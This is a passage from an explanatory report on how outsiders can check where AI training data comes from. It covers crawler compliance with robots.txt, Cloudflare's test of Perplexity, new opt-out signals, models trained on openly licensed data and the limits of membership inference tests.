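News reports most often quote figures from TollBit, which sees the logs of the publishers that use its service. In the last quarter of 2024, by its count, 3.3 percent of AI bot requests went to pages that robots.txt had closed to them. That share rose to 13.26 percent in the second quarter of 2025. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, it reached 30 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and 42 percent for ChatGPT-User.

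TollBit counts any request for a closed page as a bypass, whatever the operator has said about its own policy. A request from Perplexity-User, which its operator says generally ignores robots.txt, counts the same as one from a training crawler that breaks a promise. The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how often bots override publishers' wishes, but it overstates how often companies break their word.

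The rise could also come from more sites banning bots or from a change in the mix of bots. If bots ignored robots.txt entirely and visited 100 sites equally often, the bypass rate would be 10 percent when 10 of the sites banned them and 30 percent when 30 did, although no bot had changed its behaviour. TollBit's publishers were adding bans during this period. The mix of bots was changing too: Digiday reports that training crawls fell by about 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while page fetching rose by about a third.

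TollBit's headline figure for the first half of 2026 was that about 15 percent of the page fetchers it identified on European sites reached closed pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 30 percent, which covered all kinds of AI bot and was not limited to Europe. Much of this access to closed pages came from ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot (from the search company You.com), each of which reached closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. Claude-User did not stand out, but only 9 percent of European sites had closed themselves to it, so, as PPC Land points out, it had few bans to break.

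TollBit has an interest in these numbers because it sells publishers a paywall for bots, which is worth more if a free robots.txt notice doesn't work. Its publishers also chose to join, and outsiders cannot examine their logs. Still, its figures for ChatGPT-User fit with other evidence. At Duke in early 2025, when OpenAI still said that robots.txt instructions covered ChatGPT-User, the bot stayed out of a site that was closed to it. TollBit's 42 percent comes from the quarter in which OpenAI withdrew that assurance. The bot's behaviour may have changed before the documentation did, although one university site and a network of publishers aren't directly comparable.

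### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Logs are least useful against a scraper that poses as an ordinary browser, but a site owner can set a trap for one. Cloudflare, an American company whose network handles the traffic of more than 20 percent of web domains, set a trap for Perplexity in 2025. Perplexity runs a search engine that answers questions with summaries of web pages. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was reading pages they had closed to its bots.

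Cloudflare described the test on its blog that August. Its staff bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and gave each a robots.txt file that closed the whole site to bots. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave details of their contents. Cloudflare wrote that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It estimated this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network, on top of 20 to 25 million from the declared bots. The staff ran the same test on ChatGPT, and its ChatGPT-User bot loaded robots.txt and stopped crawling because the file barred it.

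A Perplexity spokesman dismissed the post as a sales pitch. In a longer reply, the company argued that it had fetched pages only because users had asked about them, and did not keep them for training. It also accused Cloudflare of confusing Perplexity's traffic with BrowserBase's. BrowserBase rents out browsers for software to operate, and Perplexity said it used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

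The test is persuasive because it used new domains. Perplexity could have accurately described a well-known newspaper's closed pages from an old copy or another site's summary, but nobody else had copied these sites. Perplexity's point about BrowserBase casts doubt on Cloudflare's estimate of daily traffic, which was always harder to establish, but it does not explain how details from closed sites got into the answers. Perplexity's main defence was that a user's question made the visit legitimate. The spokesman had reason to question Cloudflare's motives, because the company sells tools for blocking bots, but anyone with a few spare domains could repeat the test.

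The test does not show whether pages were used for training. A system that reads a page to answer one question may never add it to a training set, and Perplexity says its system does not.

### What never appears in the log

Cloudflare knew when its staff had asked a question, so it could look for the visit that followed. Ordinary site owners do not have that information. TollBit lists services such as Firecrawl, Apify and Zyte that collect pages for AI developers, and browsers such as Perplexity's Comet that load pages from the user's own computer. Visits from these browsers look like visits from people in a server log. TollBit (2026) reports that many commercial scraping services do not follow robots.txt unless the customer asks them to. A developer can therefore hire a service that ignores a site's robots.txt while the developer's own crawler obeys the file.

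A developer that buys a dataset or downloads one from Common Crawl leaves no entry in the server logs of the sites the data came from. Those logs will show at most a visit from the organisation that collected the data, perhaps years earlier, and many sites delete old logs after a few months.

A ban also does not remove copies made earlier. Anthropic says that banning ClaudeBot signals that a site's "future materials" should be kept out of training data. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 23 percent of reputable news sites banned at least one AI bot in September 2023, compared with nearly 60 percent in May 2025. More than a third of these sites therefore introduced their first ban after ChatGPT had been on the market for at least nine months.

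The name in the log also doesn't always show why a crawler took a page. OpenAI explains that if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may crawl the site once and use the results for both training and search. The site's log could then show only the search crawler even if its pages were also used for training. A chatbot can also use one visit to answer many questions. TollBit tested this in 2025 by asking chatbots to report a code from a web page, where it changed every second, and checking when the reported code had been current. ChatGPT reused a copy of the page for about 30 minutes. Claude loaded the page once and kept giving the same outdated code for the 16 days of the test.

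Server logs can't show whether Google and Apple honour the refusals they offer. A site owner who refuses Google-Extended asks Google not to train on pages that Googlebot still collects for search, and Googlebot's visits look the same whether or not Google complies. Logs can show ClaudeBot's operator breaking a promise about its crawler's visits, but they can't show how a company uses the pages it has collected.

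### Rewarding crawlers that behave

An operator faces few consequences for breaking a robots.txt rule, but a company that controls access to many sites can impose more. Cloudflare keeps a list of "Verified" bots whose identity it has confirmed. After its test in August 2025, it removed Perplexity from the list and began blocking the disguised traffic it had described. Cloudflare publicly gave its reasons, and few other labels in this field have been withdrawn so openly.

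In July 2026 Cloudflare stopped admitting every Verified bot to its customers' sites by default, PPC Land reports. Verified status now only makes a bot eligible, and the site owner decides whether to admit bots that collect for search, act for a user, or collect for training. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. For domains that joined on or after 15 September, it also blocks training crawlers and page fetchers by default on pages that carry advertisements. A crawler that serves both search and training, such as Googlebot, must meet the rules for both, so a customer who blocks training will block Googlebot too. This gives Google a strong reason to run separate crawlers, which would make its crawling for training visible in server logs.

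Cloudflare calls the threat of losing trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth". Losing access to a fifth of the web's domains would certainly hurt a developer more than losing a Fairly Trained badge. But Cloudflare can punish only the conduct it detects, which is mostly how bots behave when they request pages. It also profits from selling protection, sets the rules and judges who has broken them, so a company that thinks it was wrongly delisted has to appeal to Cloudflare itself.

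Spoofing makes any such scheme harder to run, because an impostor can damage an honest crawler's reputation. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare helped to develop, addresses this with digital signatures. The crawler's operator publishes a public key on its website, and the crawler signs each request with the matching secret key. The signature covers the name of the site being visited and an expiry time. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A program that falsely calls itself GPTBot cannot produce a valid signature, and a copied one does not work on another site or after it expires. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

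A signature proves who sent a request but doesn't show what the sender will do with the page. Scrapers that want to stay anonymous won't sign, so signatures put pressure on them only where a site blocks unsigned bots and can tell bots from people. Cloudflare has also proposed requiring hired services to pass on the name of the company they are working for. If BrowserBase had done this in 2025, Cloudflare and Perplexity would have had much less to dispute.

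### New ways to refuse training

Several groups have tried to replace the list of crawler names in robots.txt with a single statement of how content may be used. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, counts at least ten such methods, which do not always agree.

The most promising effort to let publishers state their preferences to AI crawlers comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It formed a working group on AI preferences, AIPREF, in January 2025. By June the group reported that it was close to finishing, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), but more than a year later its draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carried a notice that the contents did not reflect a consensus of the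 group.

Four developers have gone ahead with a narrower version. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour one shared signal, and an Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, submitted the specification to the IETF the same day, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. The signal uses the ordinary grammar of robots.txt. Where the owner would normally name a crawler, they write a special name that stands for a use:

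```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses training on everything except the press kit. The four companies that back the signal have different timetables. Anthropic says it has begun to recognise it and is extending it across its services. Microsoft has promised to follow it from 1 February 2027, and Google from early 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives no date beyond "the coming months". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, notes that publishers still depend on the companies to honour it. Apple, Meta, Perplexity and ByteDance are not among the four.

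The details may surprise site owners. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a general rule for all bots does not count as a refusal under the new signal, so owners who closed their whole site years ago still have to add the new lines. Anthropic gives priority to any rule that names ClaudeBot, so if a site once admitted ClaudeBot by name and now adds the shared refusal, Anthropic will keep collecting its pages for training until the owner deletes the older rule. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older page labels, NoArchive and NoCache, as refusals, so sites that rely on them will lose their opt-out unless they switch.

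Two other signals are further from general acceptance among developers:

- *Content Signals.* Cloudflare introduced these in 2025 as a line in robots.txt that gives separate answers for search, for use in AI answers and for training. Mehri and colleagues found the line on 26 of their 569 startup sites and did not test whether any AI company reads it. Cloudflare says that bots which abuse the signals will lose Verified status, so there is at least a penalty. The three categories are also before the IETF as a proposal, IETF's *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*.
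- *Really Simple Licensing.* This lets a publisher attach licence terms, including a price, to its robots.txt file. Reddit, Yahoo and other large sites backed it at its launch in September 2025, but no leading AI developer had then agreed to pay on those terms.

A shared refusal saves owners a lot of work, and in the EU it could strengthen their position under the text-and-data-mining exception. But it is harder to check than a refusal addressed to a single crawler. An owner who tells GPTBot to stay out can search the server log for its visits. According to Sasson, Google will treat the shared signal as a refusal of Google-Extended, so Googlebot will keep visiting and the owner will have to trust Google about what happens to the pages.

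## Models trained only on licensed, open or public-domain data

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can check what it contains instead of relying on the developer's word. An illustrator can search it for her drawings, and a newspaper for its articles, without a certifier's help or a court order.

Outsiders do inspect the training data that developers publish. The Pile, a large text collection that anyone could download, included a set of pirated books called Books3. Its publishers took The Pile offline after criticism over the books, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). In 2023 researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION's public index. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) note in *Common Corpus* that LAION withdrew the index and reissued it the following year without the suspect entries. A company holding the same material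 on a private server would probably have escaped both complaints. Publishing data is therefore a signal in Spence's sense, because a developer with pirated books has much more to lose by it than one without.

Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer used only that data to train the model. An outsider could repeat the training and see whether it produces a similar model, but a match would show only that the published data could have produced the original. Langlais and colleagues used 23,040 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the larger of their two small models, which would cost about $58,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a model many times larger.

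### Three collections and three definitions of clean

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built *The Common Pile v0.1* to find out whether a good language model could be trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The dataset contains about eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, old books and Wikipedia. The team accepted a licence only if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. This rule allows Creative Commons licences that require credit, including "share-alike" licences, which require adaptations to carry the same terms, but not licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. The team also avoided text written by other language models, because nobody has settled whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

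Langlais and colleagues at PleIAs, a French company, apply similar rules to more languages. Their Common Corpus holds about two trillion tokens of government records, digitised books and newspapers, scientific papers, code and web text, with at least ten billion tokens in each of nine languages.

KL3M, whose language model holds a Fairly Trained certificate, has the strictest rules of the three. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) explain in *The KL3M Data Project* that they put three questions to each source:

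1. Was the work free of copyright from the start, as US federal documents are?
2. If not, has it entered the public domain since?
3. If it is still under copyright, does its licence allow training without burdensome conditions?

The KL3M Data Project collected 132 million documents from 16 sources, mostly American legal and government records. For legal definitions, it used the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* instead of a current one.

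KL3M leaves out Wikipedia, which the other two collections include. Wikipedia's share-alike licence requires credit to its contributors, and a chatbot cannot identify which articles shaped an answer. Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, whether a developer could credit Wikipedia in a general notice. The foundation replied that a notice to customers "would not be an adequate solution to compliance". If the foundation is right, the Common Pile has a compliance problem, because about 22 percent of the tokens in its main training mixture come from Wikimedia's sites and StackExchange, a question-and-answer network that is also share-alike. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a model's answers to particular sources remains an open research problem.

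KL3M's weak point is its reliance on EDGAR, the US database of documents that companies file with the securities regulator, which supplies about 72 percent of its estimated tokens. Many of these documents are still under copyright, but Bommarito and colleagues argue that securities law and the database's terms give the public sufficient rights to them. They may be right about the law, but companies are required to file these documents, so filing them can hardly be called consent to AI training.

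An open licence is weak evidence that a creator consented to AI training. A photographer who chose a Creative Commons licence in 2009 agreed to let strangers reuse the work, but probably never considered image generators. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this and call their collection a first step.

### Scores at equal training budgets

Kandpal and colleagues used the Common Pile to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters (weights). One was trained on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The researchers compared them with models of the same size trained on the same amount of mostly unlicensed text. The table gives scores on three of their eleven tests and the average of all eleven. MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short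 programs.

| Model | Tokens read | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

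The Comma models performed competitively overall but were clearly weaker on HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday scenes. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the Common Pile contains little of the writing that helps with this benchmark, such as personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sport. People rarely put open licences on such writing.

The rival models trained on equal budgets date from 2023 and early 2024, and web collections have improved since. In a separate experiment, the team trained identical smaller models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of Common Crawl pages, averaged 43.7 on the tests. The Common Pile's training mixture scored 40.8, Common Corpus 37.6 and KL3M 36.2. Switching from good web text to the best openly licensed text therefore lowered the average by about three points. The comparison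 among the open collections is less fair because the team weighted the Common Pile's sources by how well each did on the same tests, a benefit the other collections didn't get. The tests are also in English, while much of Common Corpus is not.

The scores Langlais and colleagues report for their own models are harder to interpret. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a multilingual grammar test, scoring 0.797 against 0.799. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it scored 0.526 and Gemma 0.594, while guessing between the two possible endings would score 0.5. The researchers describe their models as comparable to others of their size, which is true on the grammar test but generous on the story test.

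Creative Commons images have also been enough to train an image generator. Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues trained CommonCanvas, introduced in 2023, using a collection of about 70 million of these images. Few had useful captions, so the team generated captions with another model, BLIP-2. They reported that people rated their largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a far larger collection of scraped images. But BLIP-2 was trained partly on images indexed by LAION. Its captions are synthetic data from a model trained on scraped work, so CommonCanvas would apparently fail Fairly Trained's rule on synthetic data, even though its images were openly licensed.

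### The cost of honouring opt-outs

Most of the web has no open licence. A developer that wants to use it without paying can at best leave out the sites that object. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects model performance in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl, and compiled a list of AI crawlers. They then made a second version of the collection without the sites that had used robots.txt to refuse crawlers on that list by January 2025, which removed 8 percent of the tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version.

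Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the model trained without sources that had refused averaged 42.8. That small lead came from one test, WinoGrande, on which both models did little better than guessing. On the other nine tests, the filtered model averaged 41.1 and the unfiltered model 41.4, and neither difference is large enough to matter. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had objected, the average across all ten tests was 42.6.

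The loss was clearer in medicine. The team took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered data and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical sites that had refused. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news sites back brought no consistent gain.

Honouring opt-outs reduced model performance so little partly because many of the works stayed in the training data. Fan and colleagues searched both versions for passages of 50 consecutive words or word fragments that also appeared on the *New York Times* site. They found matches in 0.354 percent of documents in the full version and 0.267 percent in the filtered version, which left out the newspaper's own pages. The share fell by only a quarter, largely because other sites had republished the articles.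 ANI complained of the same problem with blocking OpenAI.

The filtered model in the experiment also had plenty of replacement text, because both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of what was available. A developer that already uses nearly all the good text on the web has little other text to use and would probably lose more from filtering. Fan and colleagues caution that they do not know whether the result holds for larger models.

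### Apertus and older crawls

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt on the day it visits, so its archives contain pages from sites that refused crawlers later. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre built the Apertus models to respect these later refusals too (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). They checked sites' robots.txt files in January 2025 and removed the pages of any that had opted out, even from crawls made years earlier. They then trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The training also used Goldfish loss, which leaves some words of each passage out of the training target to make it harder for the model to memorise text word for word.

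Apertus is a much larger model than Comma, but its sourcing claim is weaker. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list the text used to train the next version in *Apertus 1.5*. In the first two stages of training, about two-thirds of that text came from two collections of filtered web pages. Both Apertus reports emphasise "openly available" data, which readers could easily take to mean openly licensed. Kandpal and colleagues warn against this reading. Collections such as FineWeb carry an open licence, but that licence covers only the compilation, and each page still belongs to whoever wrote it. Most of the writers whose pages were used to train Apertus didn't agree to this, but they, or the owners of the sites they wrote for, had not objected by the deadline.

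The deadline also affects later versions, because Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, continues training from the first version's weights. A site owner who first refused AI crawlers in the summer of 2025 could have pages kept out of the newer training data, but whatever the first version had learned from them stayed in the weights.

Opt-out records for images are also incomplete. One collection in Apertus 1.5, MINT-1T, keeps the address of the page where each picture appeared, so the team could remove pictures from sites known to have refused. This removed about 2 percent of the collection. Keeping only pictures from sites listed in the team's robots.txt database would have removed about 96 percent. The team therefore had no record of the owner's wishes for the great majority of the collection, and treated that as permission. Some other image collections record only where the file is stored,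 so the team noted that it could not apply opt-outs to them.

Few developers of models this large disclose such awkward details. Outsiders can find them because Xu and colleagues publish a list of every dataset with its version and licence.

### How far behind the frontier

None of these models is close to the best systems of late 2026, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer without publishing their weights or data. Apertus is far behind even models that anyone can download. The table gives averages from Xu and colleagues for models before chatbot training. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public training data, while Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3.5 but not its data.

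| Model | Parameters | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, maths and code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | 44.4 | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 47.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 51.5 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 67.7 | 82.8 | 53.6 |

Apertus keeps up with other models in languages other than English, which its developers made a priority. Elsewhere it trails models less than half its size. Its data can't fully explain this, since OLMo 3 was also trained on public data and does much better at maths and code. Xu and colleagues suspect that they trained the 70-billion-parameter model with too low a learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights.

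The Comma results roughly separate the effects of data and computing. The Comma model trained on a trillion tokens of openly licensed text did not score measurably lower than models from 2023. In the smaller experiment, openly licensed text produced scores about three points lower than better web text did. Qwen3 8B beats the one-trillion-token Comma model by 16.6 points, but it was trained on 36 times as much text and with newer methods, so most of that gap seems to come from the size and quality of the training run rather than the licences.

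But the licences also limit the size of the training run. After filtering, the Common Pile holds roughly 460 billion tokens, so a run of 36 trillion tokens would need about 78 passes through it. The two-trillion-token Comma model already trained on some sources up to 16 times and gained only 2.7 points over the smaller version. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus is currently large enough only for small models. Even with unlimited chips, a laboratory could not build a frontier model from either collection by the usual methods.

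Several newer projects have narrower aims. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish published before 1918, and includes a table giving the legal basis for using each document. For 93 percent of the documents from the Internet Archive, the library that held the original stated that it was in the public domain. Few large collections offer evidence this specific, but these models learned nothing about the world after 1918. Other projects supplement open text with paid licences, so they can't publish all their training data.

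### Labels that are wrong

All the open collections rely on licence labels, which are often wrong or missing. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 datasets that developers use to turn language models into chatbots. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of datasets, and more than half of the labels they gave were wrong.

Licensing errors spread when people adapt one another's datasets. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports that the Tamil Alpaca dataset was labelled as permitting commercial use, although it was based on Stanford University data whose licence forbids that. The developers released their model for commercial use anyway because they believe a model isn't a copy or adaptation of its training data, though they admit that this question is unsettled.

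Other false labels come from people who post work that isn't theirs. Someone who uploads another person's documentary to YouTube can mark it as Creative Commons, and a program that reads the label will accept it. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". To avoid it in the Common Pile, they hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material. Common Corpus includes transcripts of about two million videos that carried the label. For scientific papers it relies on the catalogue OpenAlex, which Kandpal and colleagues rejected because its licence information is unreliable. A buyer therefore has more reason to trust the Common Pile's labels than those in Common Corpus, although the Common Pile's creators expect some errors remain.

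A Creative Commons logo at the foot of a blog post may apply to the whole post or only to a single photograph. Kandpal and colleagues searched Common Crawl for such marks, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where all the content was openly licensed.

A public-domain label can be correct in one country and wrong in another. British copyright lasts for 70 years after the end of the year in which the author died, so George Orwell's *Animal Farm* has been free to use in Britain since January 2021, because Orwell died in 1950. In the United States, copyright in a book of that age lasts 95 years from publication, so *Animal Farm*, published in 1945, stays protected until January 2041. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, published in 1922, is free to use in the United States but protected in Britain until the end of 2035, because Eliot lived until 1965. The Common Pile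 follows the American rule and includes scanned books published before 1929. That is reasonable for an American project, but it doesn't meet Fairly Trained's requirement that a work be in the public domain everywhere.

Publishing training data helps to catch licensing mistakes. Bommarito and colleagues wrote that even a cursory examination of Common Corpus revealed a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material. They gave no figure and are building a competing collection, so the claim deserves some caution. But anyone can download Common Corpus and check it, which is impossible with a private collection.

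### Commercial models with licensed data

Companies that sell models trained on licensed data usually keep the data private, partly because the licences rarely allow them to redistribute the works. Most of what the public knows about the contracts comes from announcements.

- *Music.* ElevenLabs launched a music generator in August 2025 with licences from Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the music publisher Kobalt. Kobalt said its artists had to opt in. Klay, a startup, announced agreements with all three major record companies that November.
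- *Images.* Getty Images has said that it shares revenue from its generator with the photographers whose pictures it used. Adobe promotes its Firefly generator as trained on licensed work, although its stock library included AI-generated pictures, a case that a later section covers.
- *Video.* Moonvalley sells a video generator called Marey to film studios and says that it trained the model only on licensed footage.

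These announcements name partners and sometimes describe how artists will be paid. They rarely list the works, give the price or quote the clause that permits training. A singer whose label has signed with Klay can infer that her recordings might be included, but can't look them up. An outsider could confirm a deal with a named partner, but not that the company used no other training data.

Some developers publish everything except the licensed part. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) documents the open text behind a Dutch language model, which was also trained on a private set licensed specifically for it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which describes the model Soofi S, goes further by listing every source and how much each contributed. The one source the developers can't release in any form is Genios, a commercially licensed corpus that supplied 1.3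 percent of the effective tokens in the first phase of training. Outsiders still have to trust the developers about Genios, but they know how large its share was. A company whose data is all licensed could at least publish the same kind of list, with the name of each licensor and the number of works.

### Whether licensing favours rich companies

Some people object that if developers had to pay for data, only the richest could build models. A $5 million licence is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but all of it for a startup earning $5 million. Owners of large catalogues also have reason to prefer a few big customers to hundreds of small ones. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

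Bommarito and colleagues reply that fair payment is unlikely to slow development much, given how much investors and governments already spend on AI. That answers the worry about innovation better than the worry about small companies, since most of the money goes to large ones. Their other suggestions would help a startup more. Royalties could rise with a developer's revenue, so that it pays little until it earns something. A compulsory licence would let any developer use a work for a set fee, but the illustrator could not refuse, although she would be paid.

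Open collections also weaken the objection, because they cost a startup nothing to download. Their creators have already done expensive work, such as checking licences and correcting scanned text, that each small company would otherwise have to repeat. Text is easier to supply this way than music or film, where recent work is valuable and seldom openly licensed. Free data does not remove the cost of computing, however, or give a small company access to a machine like the one used for Apertus, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained on as many as 4,096 processors at a public supercomputing centre.

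## Tests on the finished model: can they reveal what it was trained on?

When a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders can examine only the finished model, but training leaves traces in it. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text from elsewhere, and it can sometimes reproduce long passages of that data word for word. Tests for these traces can occasionally expose a false claim about where the data came from, but they do very little to confirm that a claim is true.

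### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced it as a privacy threat in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), since the presence of a patient's record in a hospital dataset can itself be sensitive.

To test whether a language model was trained on a novel, the tester runs the novel's text through the model. At each point the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the tester records the probability of the word that actually comes next. The average over the whole novel is a score for how well the model predicted it. The tester sets a threshold and flags any work that scores above it.

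Some novels score high because they are full of stock phrases, so the test will flag a few that the developer never trained on. The test's false-alarm rate is the share of unused works it flags, and its detection rate is the share of used works it flags. Raising the score needed to flag a work lowers both rates.

Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 of its books using a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 5 percent. (These figures are invented.) The table gives the average results.

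| Books the developer used | Used books flagged | Unused books flagged | Total flags | Chance that a flagged book was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 36% |
| 500 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

If the test flagged 50 of the publisher's 1,000 books, that would be strong evidence that the developer used some of them, because chance alone would rarely produce more than 20 flags. But a flag on one novel means little unless the publisher already has a good idea of how many books the developer used. The lack of a flag is even weaker evidence. If the developer used 100 of the books, a randomly chosen book has a 10 percent chance of being in the training data, and an unflagged one still has a 9.6 percent chance.

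### Results on language models

Researchers long disagreed about whether these tests did badly because the tests were poor or because one document leaves hardly any trace. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data and the order in which it was used. They sorted documents into 7,814 pairs similar in subject, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to choose one document from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training with the chosen documents swapped in. The institute's own run was otherwise the same, so they could compare two models that differed almost only in those documents.

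No outsider testing a commercial model could make that comparison. Even with it, the team's main test caught only 3.8 percent of the documents the model had trained on once, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best variant, with a separate threshold for each kind of document, caught 31.4 percent.

Researchers often report a test's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training document above a randomly chosen document not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The main test reached 0.767. Tests that examined only the finished model, as most outsiders would have to, scored within 0.07 of guessing.

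Repetition made detection much easier. The test began to detect most of the research papers once the team had inserted each one between four and eight times. A famous novel that thousands of websites quote is therefore easier to detect than an obscure one that a developer copied once.

Collections were also easier to detect than single documents. With a near-identical model for comparison, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had learned from the chosen documents, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The test needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public version of the model from before this stage of training.

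Training on research papers also made it easier for the model to predict papers that the team had left out. This rise was almost twice as large as the extra rise from including a particular paper. A tester who compared the two models without matched pairs could easily have mistaken the effect of training on similar papers for evidence that a particular paper was in the training data. That should worry anyone who hopes to use such a test in court.

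In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They matched used and unused texts for wording and, where they could, for quality and date. The best AUC was 0.68, and one of the tests that reached it was among the oldest and simplest. It compares the model's predictions with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Collections of maths exercises were the exception, and in the largest model some tests identified one collection almost perfectly. That helps someone who suspects a developer of training on exam questions, but not a novelist who wants to know whether their book was used. Without the matching, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42, and it could rise or fall.

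Other studies also find that single documents are hard to detect. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that no test did significantly better than guessing on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for comparison, far more than any creator could afford, yet the AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Of the 1,000 documents that their test rated most likely to be in the data, 287 were not, compared with about 500 for a random choice. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that earlier reports of better results were often misleading because the tests were partly detecting whether text was old or new.

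All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved as models grew to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, so there is no strong reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

### Why outsiders cannot measure the false-alarm rate

A better test would still face a problem that Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) describe in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. An author who accuses a developer of training on her novel has to show that the test would rarely have flagged it if the developer had left it out. Measuring this would require training the model again without the novel. Outsiders can't do that because they don't know the rest of the data or the exact training method, and they couldn't afford the computing.

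Testers therefore estimate the false-alarm rate from other texts. They might use articles published after the model's training ended, which the developer cannot have used, but the model may predict these less accurately simply because they mention newer events. If the true false-alarm rate for the publisher's 1,000 books were 5 percent rather than 1 percent, the test would flag about 50 of them even if the developer had used none.

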